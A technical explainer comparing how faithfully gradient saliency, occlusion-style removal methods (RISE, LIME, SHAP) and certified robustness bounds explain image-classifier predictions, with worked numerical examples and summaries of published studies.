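# Faithfulness of feature-importance methods: certified bounds, gradient saliency and occlusion compared

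## Importance scores, faithfulness and certified robustness

A feature-importance method gives each part of a machine-learning model's input an importance score, a number for how much that part mattered to a single prediction. For an image classifier, the parts are pixels or small regions. The scores for one image can be displayed as an importance map, also called a saliency map, heat map or attribution map. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, and they often rank the same pixels differently.

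Gradient saliency measures the slope of the classifier's output, occlusion measures how much the output changes when pixels are removed, and certified methods prove limits on how far the output can move when pixels change. Certified methods borrow their tools from certified robustness, which was developed to protect classifiers against tampering and only later used to explain them.

### Classifiers, logits and the margin

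An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes of animals and vehicles, contains colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Each picture is a list of 3,072 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier, now almost always a neural network, is a function f that turns such a list x into one raw score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit.

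Suppose a network with three classes gives a photograph a logit of 7.1 for "bird", 4.3 for "cat" and 1.0 for "dog". The prediction is "bird". A standard formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities of about 94%, 6% and 0.2%. The margin is the logit of the predicted class minus the highest logit of any other class, here 7.1 − 4.3 = 2.8. In symbols, with i for the predicted class and j for any other,

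m(x) = fᵢ(x) − maxⱼ fⱼ(x).

If the image changes while i stays fixed, the prediction holds for as long as the margin stays above zero.

Two importance maps of the same prediction can differ solely because one explains a logit and the other explains a margin. For example, a pixel that raises the "bird" and "cat" logits by the same amount leaves the margin between them unchanged. Importance methods usually explain one logit, a convention Sarpong and Commey (2026) follow in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, whereas robustness research focuses on the margin.

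### Faithfulness and plausibility

People use importance maps to check whether a classifier is working from sensible evidence. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) reports that developers of mammography classifiers routinely show maps alongside the score, and that viewers conclude the tumour drove the score when the bright area falls on it. That inference can be wrong, and so can the inference that a tumour outside the bright area didn't matter. Jaheen examined three networks on 1,345 mammogram views with cancer. The peak of Grad-CAM, a common type of map, landed on the lesion in 58% of cases in less dense breasts and 44% in dense ones. Differences in the kinds of lesion explained about half of that gap. But the networks also relied less on the lesions in dense breasts, because the malignancy score fell by less when Jaheen filled in the lesion with surrounding tissue. So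 when a map misses the tumour, the map may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the classifier used something else.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does to reach its prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They wrote about language models, but the terms also apply to image models. Researchers often score plausibility for images by counting how many of the important pixels fall inside a hand-drawn outline of the object, as *EvalAttAI* (2023) describes.

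Jacovi and Goldberg argue that nobody can judge faithfulness by eye, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies the model and will therefore be wrong on some input. Several competing measures of faithfulness now exist, but none is enough on its own to establish how faithful an explanation is.

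Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, shows that a map can look convincing without reflecting what the network learned. Like an ordinary gradient computation, it works backwards from a logit to the pixels, but it discards negative values at every ReLU (a unit that passes positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero). The resulting maps are crisp. For a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, the map traces the bird, so a viewer would naturally conclude that the network had recognised the bird by its shape. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same. It also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

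Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that, in a three-layer convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, Guided Backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image regardless of the class being explained. In a trained network, its map of a tabby cat also hardly changed when they chose a different class. The plain gradient's map was noisy and unattractive, but it changed with the class, so it depended more on the decision it was supposed to explain.

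Some researchers criticise the randomisation test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a reformulated version, with several objects combined in one image, that Guided Backpropagation passes. Passing is weak evidence of faithfulness, though. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reran the original test on current methods and cautions that a map can be sensitive to the weights without being faithful. Failing is stronger evidence against a method, because a map that looks the same after the learned weights are randomised has little to do with what the network learned.

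Conversely, a map can look odd and still be right when a classifier has learned a shortcut. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted pictures of clothing onto unrelated backgrounds and, in one version, added a coloured square in the corner that tended to appear with a particular class. Their networks learned to rely on the square, so a map that highlights it is faithful, even if it looks nothing like a shirt.

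The same researchers trained networks to keep their gradients on the clothing, which changed the importance maps far more than it changed the classifier. The share of importance that fell on the clothing rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, while accuracy on images with scrambled shortcuts rose by at most 1.6 points.

### Adversarial perturbations and the ε-ball

Certified bounds began as an answer to a security problem. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could make a trained network misclassify an image with a change that a person could hardly see. They searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, and got AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, to label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich". Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example and the change an adversarial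 perturbation. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats the stock illustration, in which a network correctly labels a picture of a panda but mislabels a second picture that looks identical.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained that invisible changes can have such an effect because a very large number of them all push the score the same way. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n input numbers, with weights of average size m. If every input moves by a small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score rises by ε × m × n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. With weights averaging 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the size of change that fooled a network in their best-known example, the score moves by about 10.5, several times the margin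 of 2.8 in the bird example, although no single pixel changes visibly.

To reason about "small" changes, researchers need a measure of size, or norm. Write δ for the list of changes to the input numbers. Two norms dominate the field:

- The l-infinity norm of δ is the largest change to any single number. A limit of ε means that every number may move by up to ε, all of them at once.
- The l-2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A limit of ε here works as a shared budget, which a perturbation can spread over the image or spend on a few pixels.

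The ε-ball around an image is the set of all images within distance ε of it, where ε is the perturbation radius. For an input of two numbers, the ball is a square under the l-infinity norm and a disc under the l-2 norm.

*VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust classifiers with ordinary ones, uses the customary radii for CIFAR-10: 8/255 (about 0.03) for l-infinity and 0.5 for l-2. Neither ball contains the other. The l-2 ball allows one input value to change by half its full range, about sixteen times what the l-infinity ball allows. But if all 3,072 values change by 8/255, the total change has a Euclidean length of about 1.7, far outside the l-2 ball. The choice of norm therefore affects importance scores, because it determines whether changing a single pixel can do much damage.

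### Attacks and certificates

An attack searches for an adversarial example inside the ball. Finding one proves that the network is not robust at that image and radius, but failing to find one does not prove that it is robust, because the search may have stopped in the wrong place. In *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022) make this point against importance methods built on attacks.

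Checking every image is infeasible because the l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 picture can contain about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images, even if pixels can only take the 256 levels of an ordinary image file. Random sampling is a poor substitute. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could barely read them, and a network still classified about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large made the network misclassify every digit.

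A certified bound works from the other side. Instead of trying points, a verifier passes whole ranges of values through the network and derives a limit that holds for every point in the ball, including those no attack would ever reach. What one would like to know is the true worst case, the smallest margin anywhere in the ball. Any point an attack finds has a margin at or above that minimum. A certified lower bound lies at or below it. So

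certified bound ≤ true worst-case margin ≤ margin at the attack's best point.

Suppose the best attack lowers the bird's margin from 2.8 to 0.4, and the certified bound is −1.5. The true minimum is between −1.5 and 0.4, so we don't know whether the prediction can flip. A certified bound of 0.1 would have proved that it cannot flip.

A negative bound may mean that the network is fragile or just that the bound is too loose, so it does not prove that the prediction can flip, as Li, Xie and Li (2020) explain in their survey *SoK*. Exact verification is possible, but the computation it requires can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so researchers usually use looser bounds for large networks.

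A network can withstand nearly every attack tried on it and still be very hard to certify. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a network on attacked images of handwritten digits. AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, failed on 98.97% of the test images at an l-infinity radius of 0.1, yet a leading verifier, given 1,000 seconds, could not certify any of the first ten. They then trained a second network of the same design with verification in mind. AutoAttack failed on 98.55% of the images for that network, and the verifier certified 98.53%. The first network may well be just as robust, but nobody has proved it. An importance score built on attacks can therefore overlook a pixel that matters, while one built on loose bounds can flag a pixel that does not.

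### Three questions about a pixel

Gradient saliency measures how fast the logit changes at a given image when a pixel changes by a vanishingly small amount. Occlusion replaces the pixel with a baseline value, such as black or grey, and measures how far the logit falls. Certified methods give an upper bound on the effect that any change to the pixel of up to ε can have on the output.

An example from *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows why slope, removal and worst-case loss can rank the same inputs differently and all be correct. A person's future capital is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second, with 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second. The second has the larger slope (10 against 1.05), so it matters more to someone deciding where to put a spare dollar. The first matters more by removal,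 since losing it costs 105,000 dollars against 10,000. The worst case depends on the losses one allows. The second is the greater danger if either investment may shrink by up to 500 dollars (5,000 against 525), but the first is if either may shrink by up to half (52,500 against 5,000).

A gradient is measured in output per unit of input, while the effect of removing a feature is measured in units of output. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) draws this distinction and concludes that both kinds of answer are equally valuable. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) calls plain gradients unsuitable for measuring what a feature contributed to a particular prediction. The two positions are compatible, because a gradient is a good measure of sensitivity but misleads a reader who takes it for a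 contribution.

Importance maps often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. They attribute much of this disagreement to assumptions that are built into the methods and that users rarely see, and they think the question of which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed.

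A gradient map and an occlusion map can rank pixels in opposite orders and both be accurate, because they answer different questions. But this doesn't excuse every disagreement. A Guided Backpropagation map that barely changes when the network's weights are randomized is a poor answer to any of the three questions, and a certified score from a very loose bound may reflect the looseness of the bound more than the importance of the pixel.

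## Gradient saliency

Gradient saliency scores a pixel by the slope of a logit with respect to that pixel. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), gradient-based methods and methods that use attention weights remain among the most common ways of explaining image classifiers. Gradient-based methods take little compute, and the plain version has no settings to tune.

### The plain gradient map

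Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, whose logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values. There the size of a pixel's weight is an obvious importance score. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image x₀ a linear function approximates it:

fᵢ(x) ≈ fᵢ(x₀) + g · (x − x₀), where g = ∂fᵢ/∂x at x₀.

The gradient g has one slope for each input number and takes the place of the weights. A colour pixel has three slopes, for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value of the three as the pixel's importance score.

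One backward pass through the network gives all the slopes at once, by the same procedure that computes weight updates in training. Take a network with two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2, and two ReLU units:

- h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) = 1.0
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) = ReLU(−0.4) = 0
- f = 3h₁ + 5h₂ = 3.0

The backward pass starts at the logit and multiplies by the weights, so h₁ receives 3 and h₂ receives 5. Because h₂ is off, its 5 becomes 0. Because h₁ is on, it passes 3 × 2 = 6 to x₁ and 3 × (−1) = −3 to x₂. The gradient is therefore (6, −3), and the importance scores are its absolute values, 6 and 3.

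A gradient is exact for infinitesimal changes to the pixels but only an estimate for larger ones. The largest weight in this network, 5, does not affect the gradient because no tiny change to the pixels turns h₂ on. Reducing x₁ to zero does turn h₂ on, and the logit falls by 2.0, whereas a slope of 6 over a distance of 0.6 predicts a fall of 3.6.

Gradient saliency maps contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition, with a network trained only on image labels. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on boxes. This result is evidence that the maps are plausible more than that they are faithful.

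### Gradient times input

A slope measures sensitivity, and many users want to know what a pixel contributed. A simple repair is to multiply each slope by the pixel's value:

sₖ = xₖ × gₖ, for pixel value k.

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. In the two-pixel network, the score for x₁ is 3.6, which is too high, and the score for x₂ is −0.6, which is correct because removing x₂ raises the logit by 0.6. The scores add up to the logit, 3.0, as they always do in a ReLU network without biases (constants added at each unit).

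Shrikumar and colleagues also proved that layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the logit backwards from layer to layer, reduces to gradient times input in networks of piecewise linear units, if the calculation includes the biases. Two methods with different rationales can therefore be mathematically equivalent, in which case their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Multiplying the gradient by the input makes maps look sharper, but Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that some of the sharpness may come from the image itself. A black-and-white edge in the image produces an edge in the product even where the gradient has none. A pixel with value 0 also always scores 0. If 0 stands for black, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, however much the network relies on the ball.

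### Noise and SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps of ordinary networks are speckled with bright dots, even in the background. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that this happens because the gradient fluctuates. They moved a photograph in small steps towards a slightly noisy copy that looked identical to a person. The network classified every intermediate image correctly, but the gradient values for a single pixel changed substantially. This is expected in a ReLU network, which consists of linear pieces joined at creases where the gradient jumps.

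SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image:

ḡ(x) = (1/n) × [g(x + δ₁) + g(x + δ₂) + … + g(x + δₙ)],

where each δ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies. The method has a fault of its own, because some of the noisy copies have pixel values outside the valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining speckle to those copies and puts the proportion of such noise at up to 12.6%.

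Smilkov and colleagues based their case for SmoothGrad on visual inspection of 200 images, judging its maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient. They acknowledged that the speckle in plain gradient maps might accurately show that the network depends on scattered pixels. If so, SmoothGrad's averaging hides that dependence.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

A logit or probability can saturate, meaning that it levels off once there is strong evidence for a class. The gradient for a pixel that helped raise the score may then be near zero, so plain gradient saliency marks the pixel as irrelevant. Multiplying the gradient by the input does not help, because the product is also near zero.

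Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, regard this as a basic failure. They require that if an image differs from a baseline image in one feature, and the network's output differs too, that feature must receive a non-zero score. Their method, integrated gradients, meets the requirement by collecting slopes all the way along a straight line from the baseline image x′, usually black, to the actual image x:

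IGₖ(x) = (xₖ − x′ₖ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xₖ at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα.

In practice, a program fades the photograph in from black in 20 to 300 steps, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the difference between the photograph and black. The scores should add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Users can check the sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise adding steps if it doesn't match.

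Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the change in the output, but it doesn't determine how to divide that change among the inputs. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which rise from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients follows the straight line between these points, where x₁ is always smaller, so it gives x₁ all the credit. The Shapley method averages over every order of switching the inputs on and gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

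Sundararajan et al. (2017) argued for integrated gradients because, in their view, it is the only method that adds up gradients along a single path and always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness from other sets of axioms.

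Such theorems help to choose a formula, but they don't guarantee that a score matches the effect of removing a pixel. In the two-pixel network, integrated gradients from black gives 3.6 and −0.6, the same as gradient times input, so it also overstates the loss from removing x₁. It also has the black-ball problem, because a black pixel does not differ from a black baseline and therefore scores zero.

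### Changing the gradient but not the prediction

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raised a more fundamental objection. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so adding the same function q(x) to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged for any image. But this adds the gradient of q, which can be anything, to each logit's gradient.

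In the bird example, let q be 100 times the value of one corner pixel. That value is 0.5, so adding q raises the three logits from 7.1, 4.3 and 1.0 to 57.1, 54.3 and 51.0, and the probabilities stay the same. The slope for the corner pixel goes up by 100, so a bright dot there dominates the map.

Taking the gradient of the margin solves this problem, because q cancels when one logit is subtracted from another. The gradient of the loss, the penalty that training minimises, also avoids it, since the loss depends only on the probabilities. But Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a fine ripple to the loss can change its gradient greatly while barely changing its value. A ripple of height 0.001 changes the loss by at most 0.001, but if it oscillates at 10,000 radians per unit of pixel value, it changes the slope by up to 10. A ripple added to the margin has the same effect on the margin's gradient.

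These proofs show that such networks could be built, but not that ordinary training produces them. Ordinary gradients are far from arbitrary, as the competition result shows. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest, as an explanation, that a classifier's logits can also serve as a rough model of what images of each class look like, and that the gradient then reflects this hidden model instead of how the network tells classes apart.

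They tested the idea by training an 18-layer network in four ways on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first version had ordinary training, the second had an extra term, called score matching, that improved the hidden model of images, the third had a term that made that model worse, and the fourth had a penalty on large gradients. They then set the pixels with the lowest importance scores to the image's average value and measured how much accuracy each network kept. The score-matched and gradient-penalised networks kept the most, and the network with the worsened image model kept the least.

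The score-matched and gradient-penalised networks might be better at coping with missing pixels, so Srinivas and Fleuret used the maps from all four networks to choose which pixels to replace for the ordinary network alone. The maps from those two networks were better than the ordinary network's own gradients at identifying pixels it didn't need. Because these maps came from other networks, they presumably did well by locating what is informative in CIFAR-100 pictures generally. A map can therefore score well on a removal test without revealing anything specific to the network it is supposed to explain.

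Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners either to avoid logit gradients or to use networks trained with a gradient penalty or score matching. Both methods lowered accuracy, from 78.0% with ordinary training to 76.6% with the gradient penalty and 72.2% with score matching.

### Large slopes and informative pixels

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption behind gradient maps, that large gradients mark informative pixels. They ranked the pixels of each image by gradient size and made two new datasets, one keeping only the top k% of pixels and the other only the bottom k%, with the rest set to zero. They then trained a new network on each dataset and subtracted the bottom-k% accuracy from the top-k% accuracy. The difference should be positive if the assumption holds.

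The difference was positive for a small network trained on photographs of house numbers. On pictures of clothing, gradients did no better than a random ranking. For ordinary ResNets, a standard type of deep network, the difference was negative whenever k was below 40%, both on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of the ImageNet photographs. At those values of k, a new network learned more about the class from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest.

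A retrained network might use pixels that the original ignored, so Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew what the classifier had to use. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block, chosen at random, holds a handwritten 0 or 1 that determines the class, and the other holds a fixed, uninformative pattern. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the patterned block almost never changed a prediction. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks.

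When Shah and colleagues always put the digit at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. They concluded that gradients "leak", meaning that the gradients for one image also highlight places where the evidence appears in other images. They proved that this can happen in a simplified setting, using an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. In each input, the signal sits in one of several possible positions, and positions outside that set contain only noise. One optimal classifier, meaning one with the largest possible margin, has a gradient that is equally large at every position where the signal could appear and zero everywhere else.

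The gradient is calculated correctly. The empty position has a nonzero slope, and putting some signal there would change the output. But it is a mistake to read that sensitivity as evidence for the prediction.

### Gradients after adversarial training

Adversarial training alters each training image, within some perturbation radius, to raise the network's loss, and teaches the network to classify the altered image correctly. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that the loss gradients of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that people notice, while those of ordinary networks looked like noise. They only scaled and clipped the gradients before displaying them.

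A toy problem in the same work suggests why. One feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and many others are each only weakly correlated with it. A linear classifier that averages the weak features is more than 99% accurate. Its gradient is its weights, so its saliency map is faint and uniform across the weak features and zero at the strong one. That map is perfectly faithful to the classifier. An attacker can defeat this classifier by changing every weak feature slightly. Adversarial training instead produces a different classifier, which is 95% accurate and has a clean map because it relies on the strong feature.

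The cleaner maps from robust networks seem to be more faithful as well as more pleasing. In the retraining test by Shah and colleagues, adversarially trained networks had positive scores at every k below 100% on the house numbers and clothing, and did far better than ordinary networks on the photographs. Larger perturbation radii in training gave larger scores. In the two-block images, the adversarially trained networks' gradients highlighted the digit and suppressed the pattern.

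Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, measured the stability of gradient maps by comparing them before and after adding random noise to 1,735 ImageNet photographs. The rank correlation was about 36 times higher for robust networks than for ordinary ones. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the figure for ordinary networks must have been below about 0.03, so a little noise reshuffled their pixel rankings almost completely. The robust networks were much less accurate, though. The robust version of ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, had an accuracy of 56%, against 76% for the ordinary version.

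Bansal and colleagues found that as SmoothGrad averaged over more noisy copies of an image, its maps of an ordinary ResNet-50 became up to 1.4 times more similar to the plain gradient maps of the robust ResNet-50. A user could wrongly conclude from such a map that the ordinary network behaves like the robust one. The smoothed gradient is still a true average of the network's slopes around the image, but it is poor evidence of how the network behaves at the image itself.

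Recent work gives more reason to think that the structure in robust gradients is real, since it appears to help attackers reconstruct faces. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studies attacks that use a face-recognition network's gradients to reconstruct the people it recognises. In adversarially trained networks, those gradients trace the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face. The paper also cites evidence that networks are easier to attack when their gradients line up with the directions in which real faces vary.

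Much of the current research changes the network rather than the formula for the map. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) combines adversarial training with smoothing of the network's internal features. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) aims to produce stable maps with less computation. It links instability in the maps to curvature, the rate at which the slope changes as the image changes, and argues that curvature falls when training reaches a point where small changes to the weights have little effect. *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Visual Recognition* (2025) scored plain and integrated gradients before and after applying its method, on convolutional networks and on a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches. Most of the faithfulness scores changed, some by several points,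 although the formulas for the maps stayed the same.

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites the objection by Srinivas and Fleuret as a reason to steer an image generator with the gradients of a robust classifier, on the grounds that adversarial training makes gradients resistant to arbitrary manipulation. That claim is too strong for logit gradients. Adding the same function to every logit changes the logit gradients but leaves the probabilities unchanged, even on attacked images, so adversarial training does not prevent it. It is therefore safer to differentiate the margin than a single logit, even for a robust network.

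## Occlusion and other removal-based scores

Occlusion covers part of an image and directly measures how much the classifier's output falls, which a gradient can only estimate. Removing part of an image is hard to define, because an ordinary image classifier needs a number at every pixel.

### Sliding a patch over the image

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the network's probability for the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply and the top label became "tennis ball", since the picture also contained a ball. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in one of the network's later layers responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the prediction depended most on the wheel.

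For a patch R and a baseline value b, the occlusion score is

s(R) = f(x) − f(x with b in place of R),

where f may be a logit, a probability or a margin. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Run the network on the original image and record f(x).
2. Fill a patch in the top left corner with b, run the network again and record the fall.
3. Move the patch by a fixed step, the stride, and repeat until it has crossed the whole image.
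4. Give each pixel the average score of the patches that covered it.

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) ran occlusion on 224 by 224 pixel images with a 64 by 64 patch and a stride of 8. The patch fits in 21 positions across and 21 down, so one map takes 441 forward passes, plus one for the original image. A stride of 1 would raise the 441 to 25,921. A plain gradient map needs one forward and one backward pass.

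The patch size limits what the map can show. A 64 by 64 pixel patch covers 8% of the image, so it cannot separate an eye from the face around it. A very small patch may hardly change the output, because a good classifier can often infer the missing detail from its surroundings.

### Removing many regions at once

Covering one patch at a time misses evidence that appears twice in the image. Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a score of 10 if at least one of two ears is visible, and 0 otherwise. Covering either ear alone leaves the score at 10, so both ears get an occlusion score of 0, although the prediction depends entirely on them. RISE, LIME and SHAP address this by removing many combinations of regions.

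RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced, scores a pixel by the average output over random masks that leave the pixel visible. For N masks,

S(k) ≈ [f(x ⊙ M₁) × M₁(k) + … + f(x ⊙ M_N) × M_N(k)] / (N × E[M]).

Here Mᵢ(k) is 1 if mask i keeps pixel k and 0 if it blacks it out, ⊙ multiplies the image by the mask pixel by pixel, and E[M] is the average mask value, ½ in their experiments. They drew each mask as a 7 by 7 grid of zeros and ones, enlarged it smoothly until it was slightly larger than the image, and cropped it at a random offset. Masking each pixel independently would allow far more combinations, and such fine-grained masks might also act like adversarial perturbations. They used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another.

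With masks that hide each ear half the time, both ears get a RISE score of 10. Every other pixel gets 7.5, because at least one ear is visible in three masks out of four. An irrelevant pixel therefore doesn't score zero, and only the differences between pixels are informative.

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divides the image into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It greys out random sets of them and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs. Write zⱼ = 1 if superpixel j is visible and 0 if it is grey. LIME chooses weights w to minimise

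Σ π(z) × [f(z) − (w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_M z_M)]², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²),

where the sum runs over the sampled images, D is the distance between a sampled image and the original, and σ sets how quickly distant samples lose influence. The weight wⱼ is the importance score of superpixel j. To keep the explanation short, LIME first selects a limited number of superpixels and fits weights only for those.

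If all masks count equally, LIME gives each ear a weight of 5. As σ shrinks, the fit concentrates on images with most regions still visible, and the weights fall towards the occlusion score of 0. With equal weighting, the linear model also wrongly predicts 12.5 when both ears are visible. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the image, and they suggest reporting how well the model fits the samples. They also note that scores based on regions cannot explain some behaviour, such as a classifier labelling sepia-toned photographs "retro", because no superpixel is responsible.

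Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which applies the Shapley value from game theory. Let v(S) be the output when the classifier has only the regions in S. Out of M regions, region i scores

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)],

summed over every set S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of all M! orders in which exactly the regions in S come before i. The score is therefore the average gain from revealing region i when the regions appear in random order. Whichever ear comes first gains 10 and the other gains nothing, so each scores 5.

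Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores account for the whole output, an absent feature gets nothing, and a region's score never falls when the model changes so that the region contributes at least as much in every combination. They also showed that a linear fit like LIME's recovers Shapley values if each mask that keeps s of the M regions has the weight

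(M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)],

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s regions from M. With 64 regions, a mask that keeps just one has a weight of 1/64, and a mask that keeps half has a weight of about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. There are vastly more masks of the second kind, but even together they count for only a sixteenth as much as the masks that keep one region. The Shapley fit thus depends heavily on images that are almost empty, as well as on images that are almost complete.

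The uniqueness proof takes v as given, so it does not define what it means for a region to be absent. SHAP defines v(S) as the expected output given the visible regions, which requires knowing what the hidden regions might plausibly contain. In practice, programs assume that features are independent and fill the hidden regions with values from other images, or simplify further and use average values. Sarpong and Commey say that how absence is defined is often the most consequential choice in Shapley methods. Filling hidden regions from other images gives the same scores as filling them with content that fits the visible regions only if the features are independent, and neighbouring pixels are not.

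Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, described 26 methods, including all four above, by three choices: how to remove features, which output to measure, and how to summarise the results. They recombined these independent choices to build more than 60 new methods. Two maps can therefore disagree solely because they fill in removed features differently, even when both use the same summary.

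### What to put in place of a pixel

For a linear logit with weight wₖ on pixel value xₖ, the occlusion score is wₖ × (xₖ − b), where b is the replacement value. A pixel whose value already equals b scores zero, however large its weight. The same holds for any network, because replacing a value with itself leaves the image unchanged. As Fel and colleagues point out, a grey mask therefore underestimates the importance of grey pixels. The zero score correctly measures the effect of turning the pixel grey, but it doesn't show whether the classifier used the pixel.

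Choosing a different baseline value changes which pixel values fall in the blind spot but does not remove it. In a linear model with independent features, a pixel's SHAP score is its weight wₖ times the difference between its value and its average over the data, so a pixel of exactly average brightness scores zero whatever its weight.

The baseline colour also affects pixels whose own colour is very different from it. *LIMEtree* (2020) describes a photograph of a husky with some segments covered. When each covered segment was filled with its own mean colour, the classifier gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 77%, but when the segments were solid black, the prediction changed drastically. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) computed LIME maps with eight baseline colours and compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. For a ResNet-50,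 the maps agreed only slightly more than random ones.

A flat patch also adds sharp edges, which a classifier can treat as evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval piece of a picture on a plain background, which may be classified as a balloon. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant of occlusion that fills the patch with random pixel values. Blurring avoids the hard edges, but it leaves coarse shapes and colours behind, so the score may be too low.

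Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the removed region with realistic content. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) replaces the grey regions in LIME with inpainted ones and leaves the rest of the method unchanged. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) does the same with a newer inpainting model and shows a photograph of a band-aid for which only the new method ranks the band-aid first. The gradient also responds to the band-aid, which makes it more plausible that the older fillings missed something the classifier used, but this evidence comes from only one image.

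Inpainting can put back the evidence it was meant to remove. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) consider a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the generative model replaces the snow with more snow, the background appears not to matter. If it replaces the dog with snow, the evidence for "husky" grows. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that its inpainting model worked poorly on scattered single pixels and often added a new object when filling more than half of the image.

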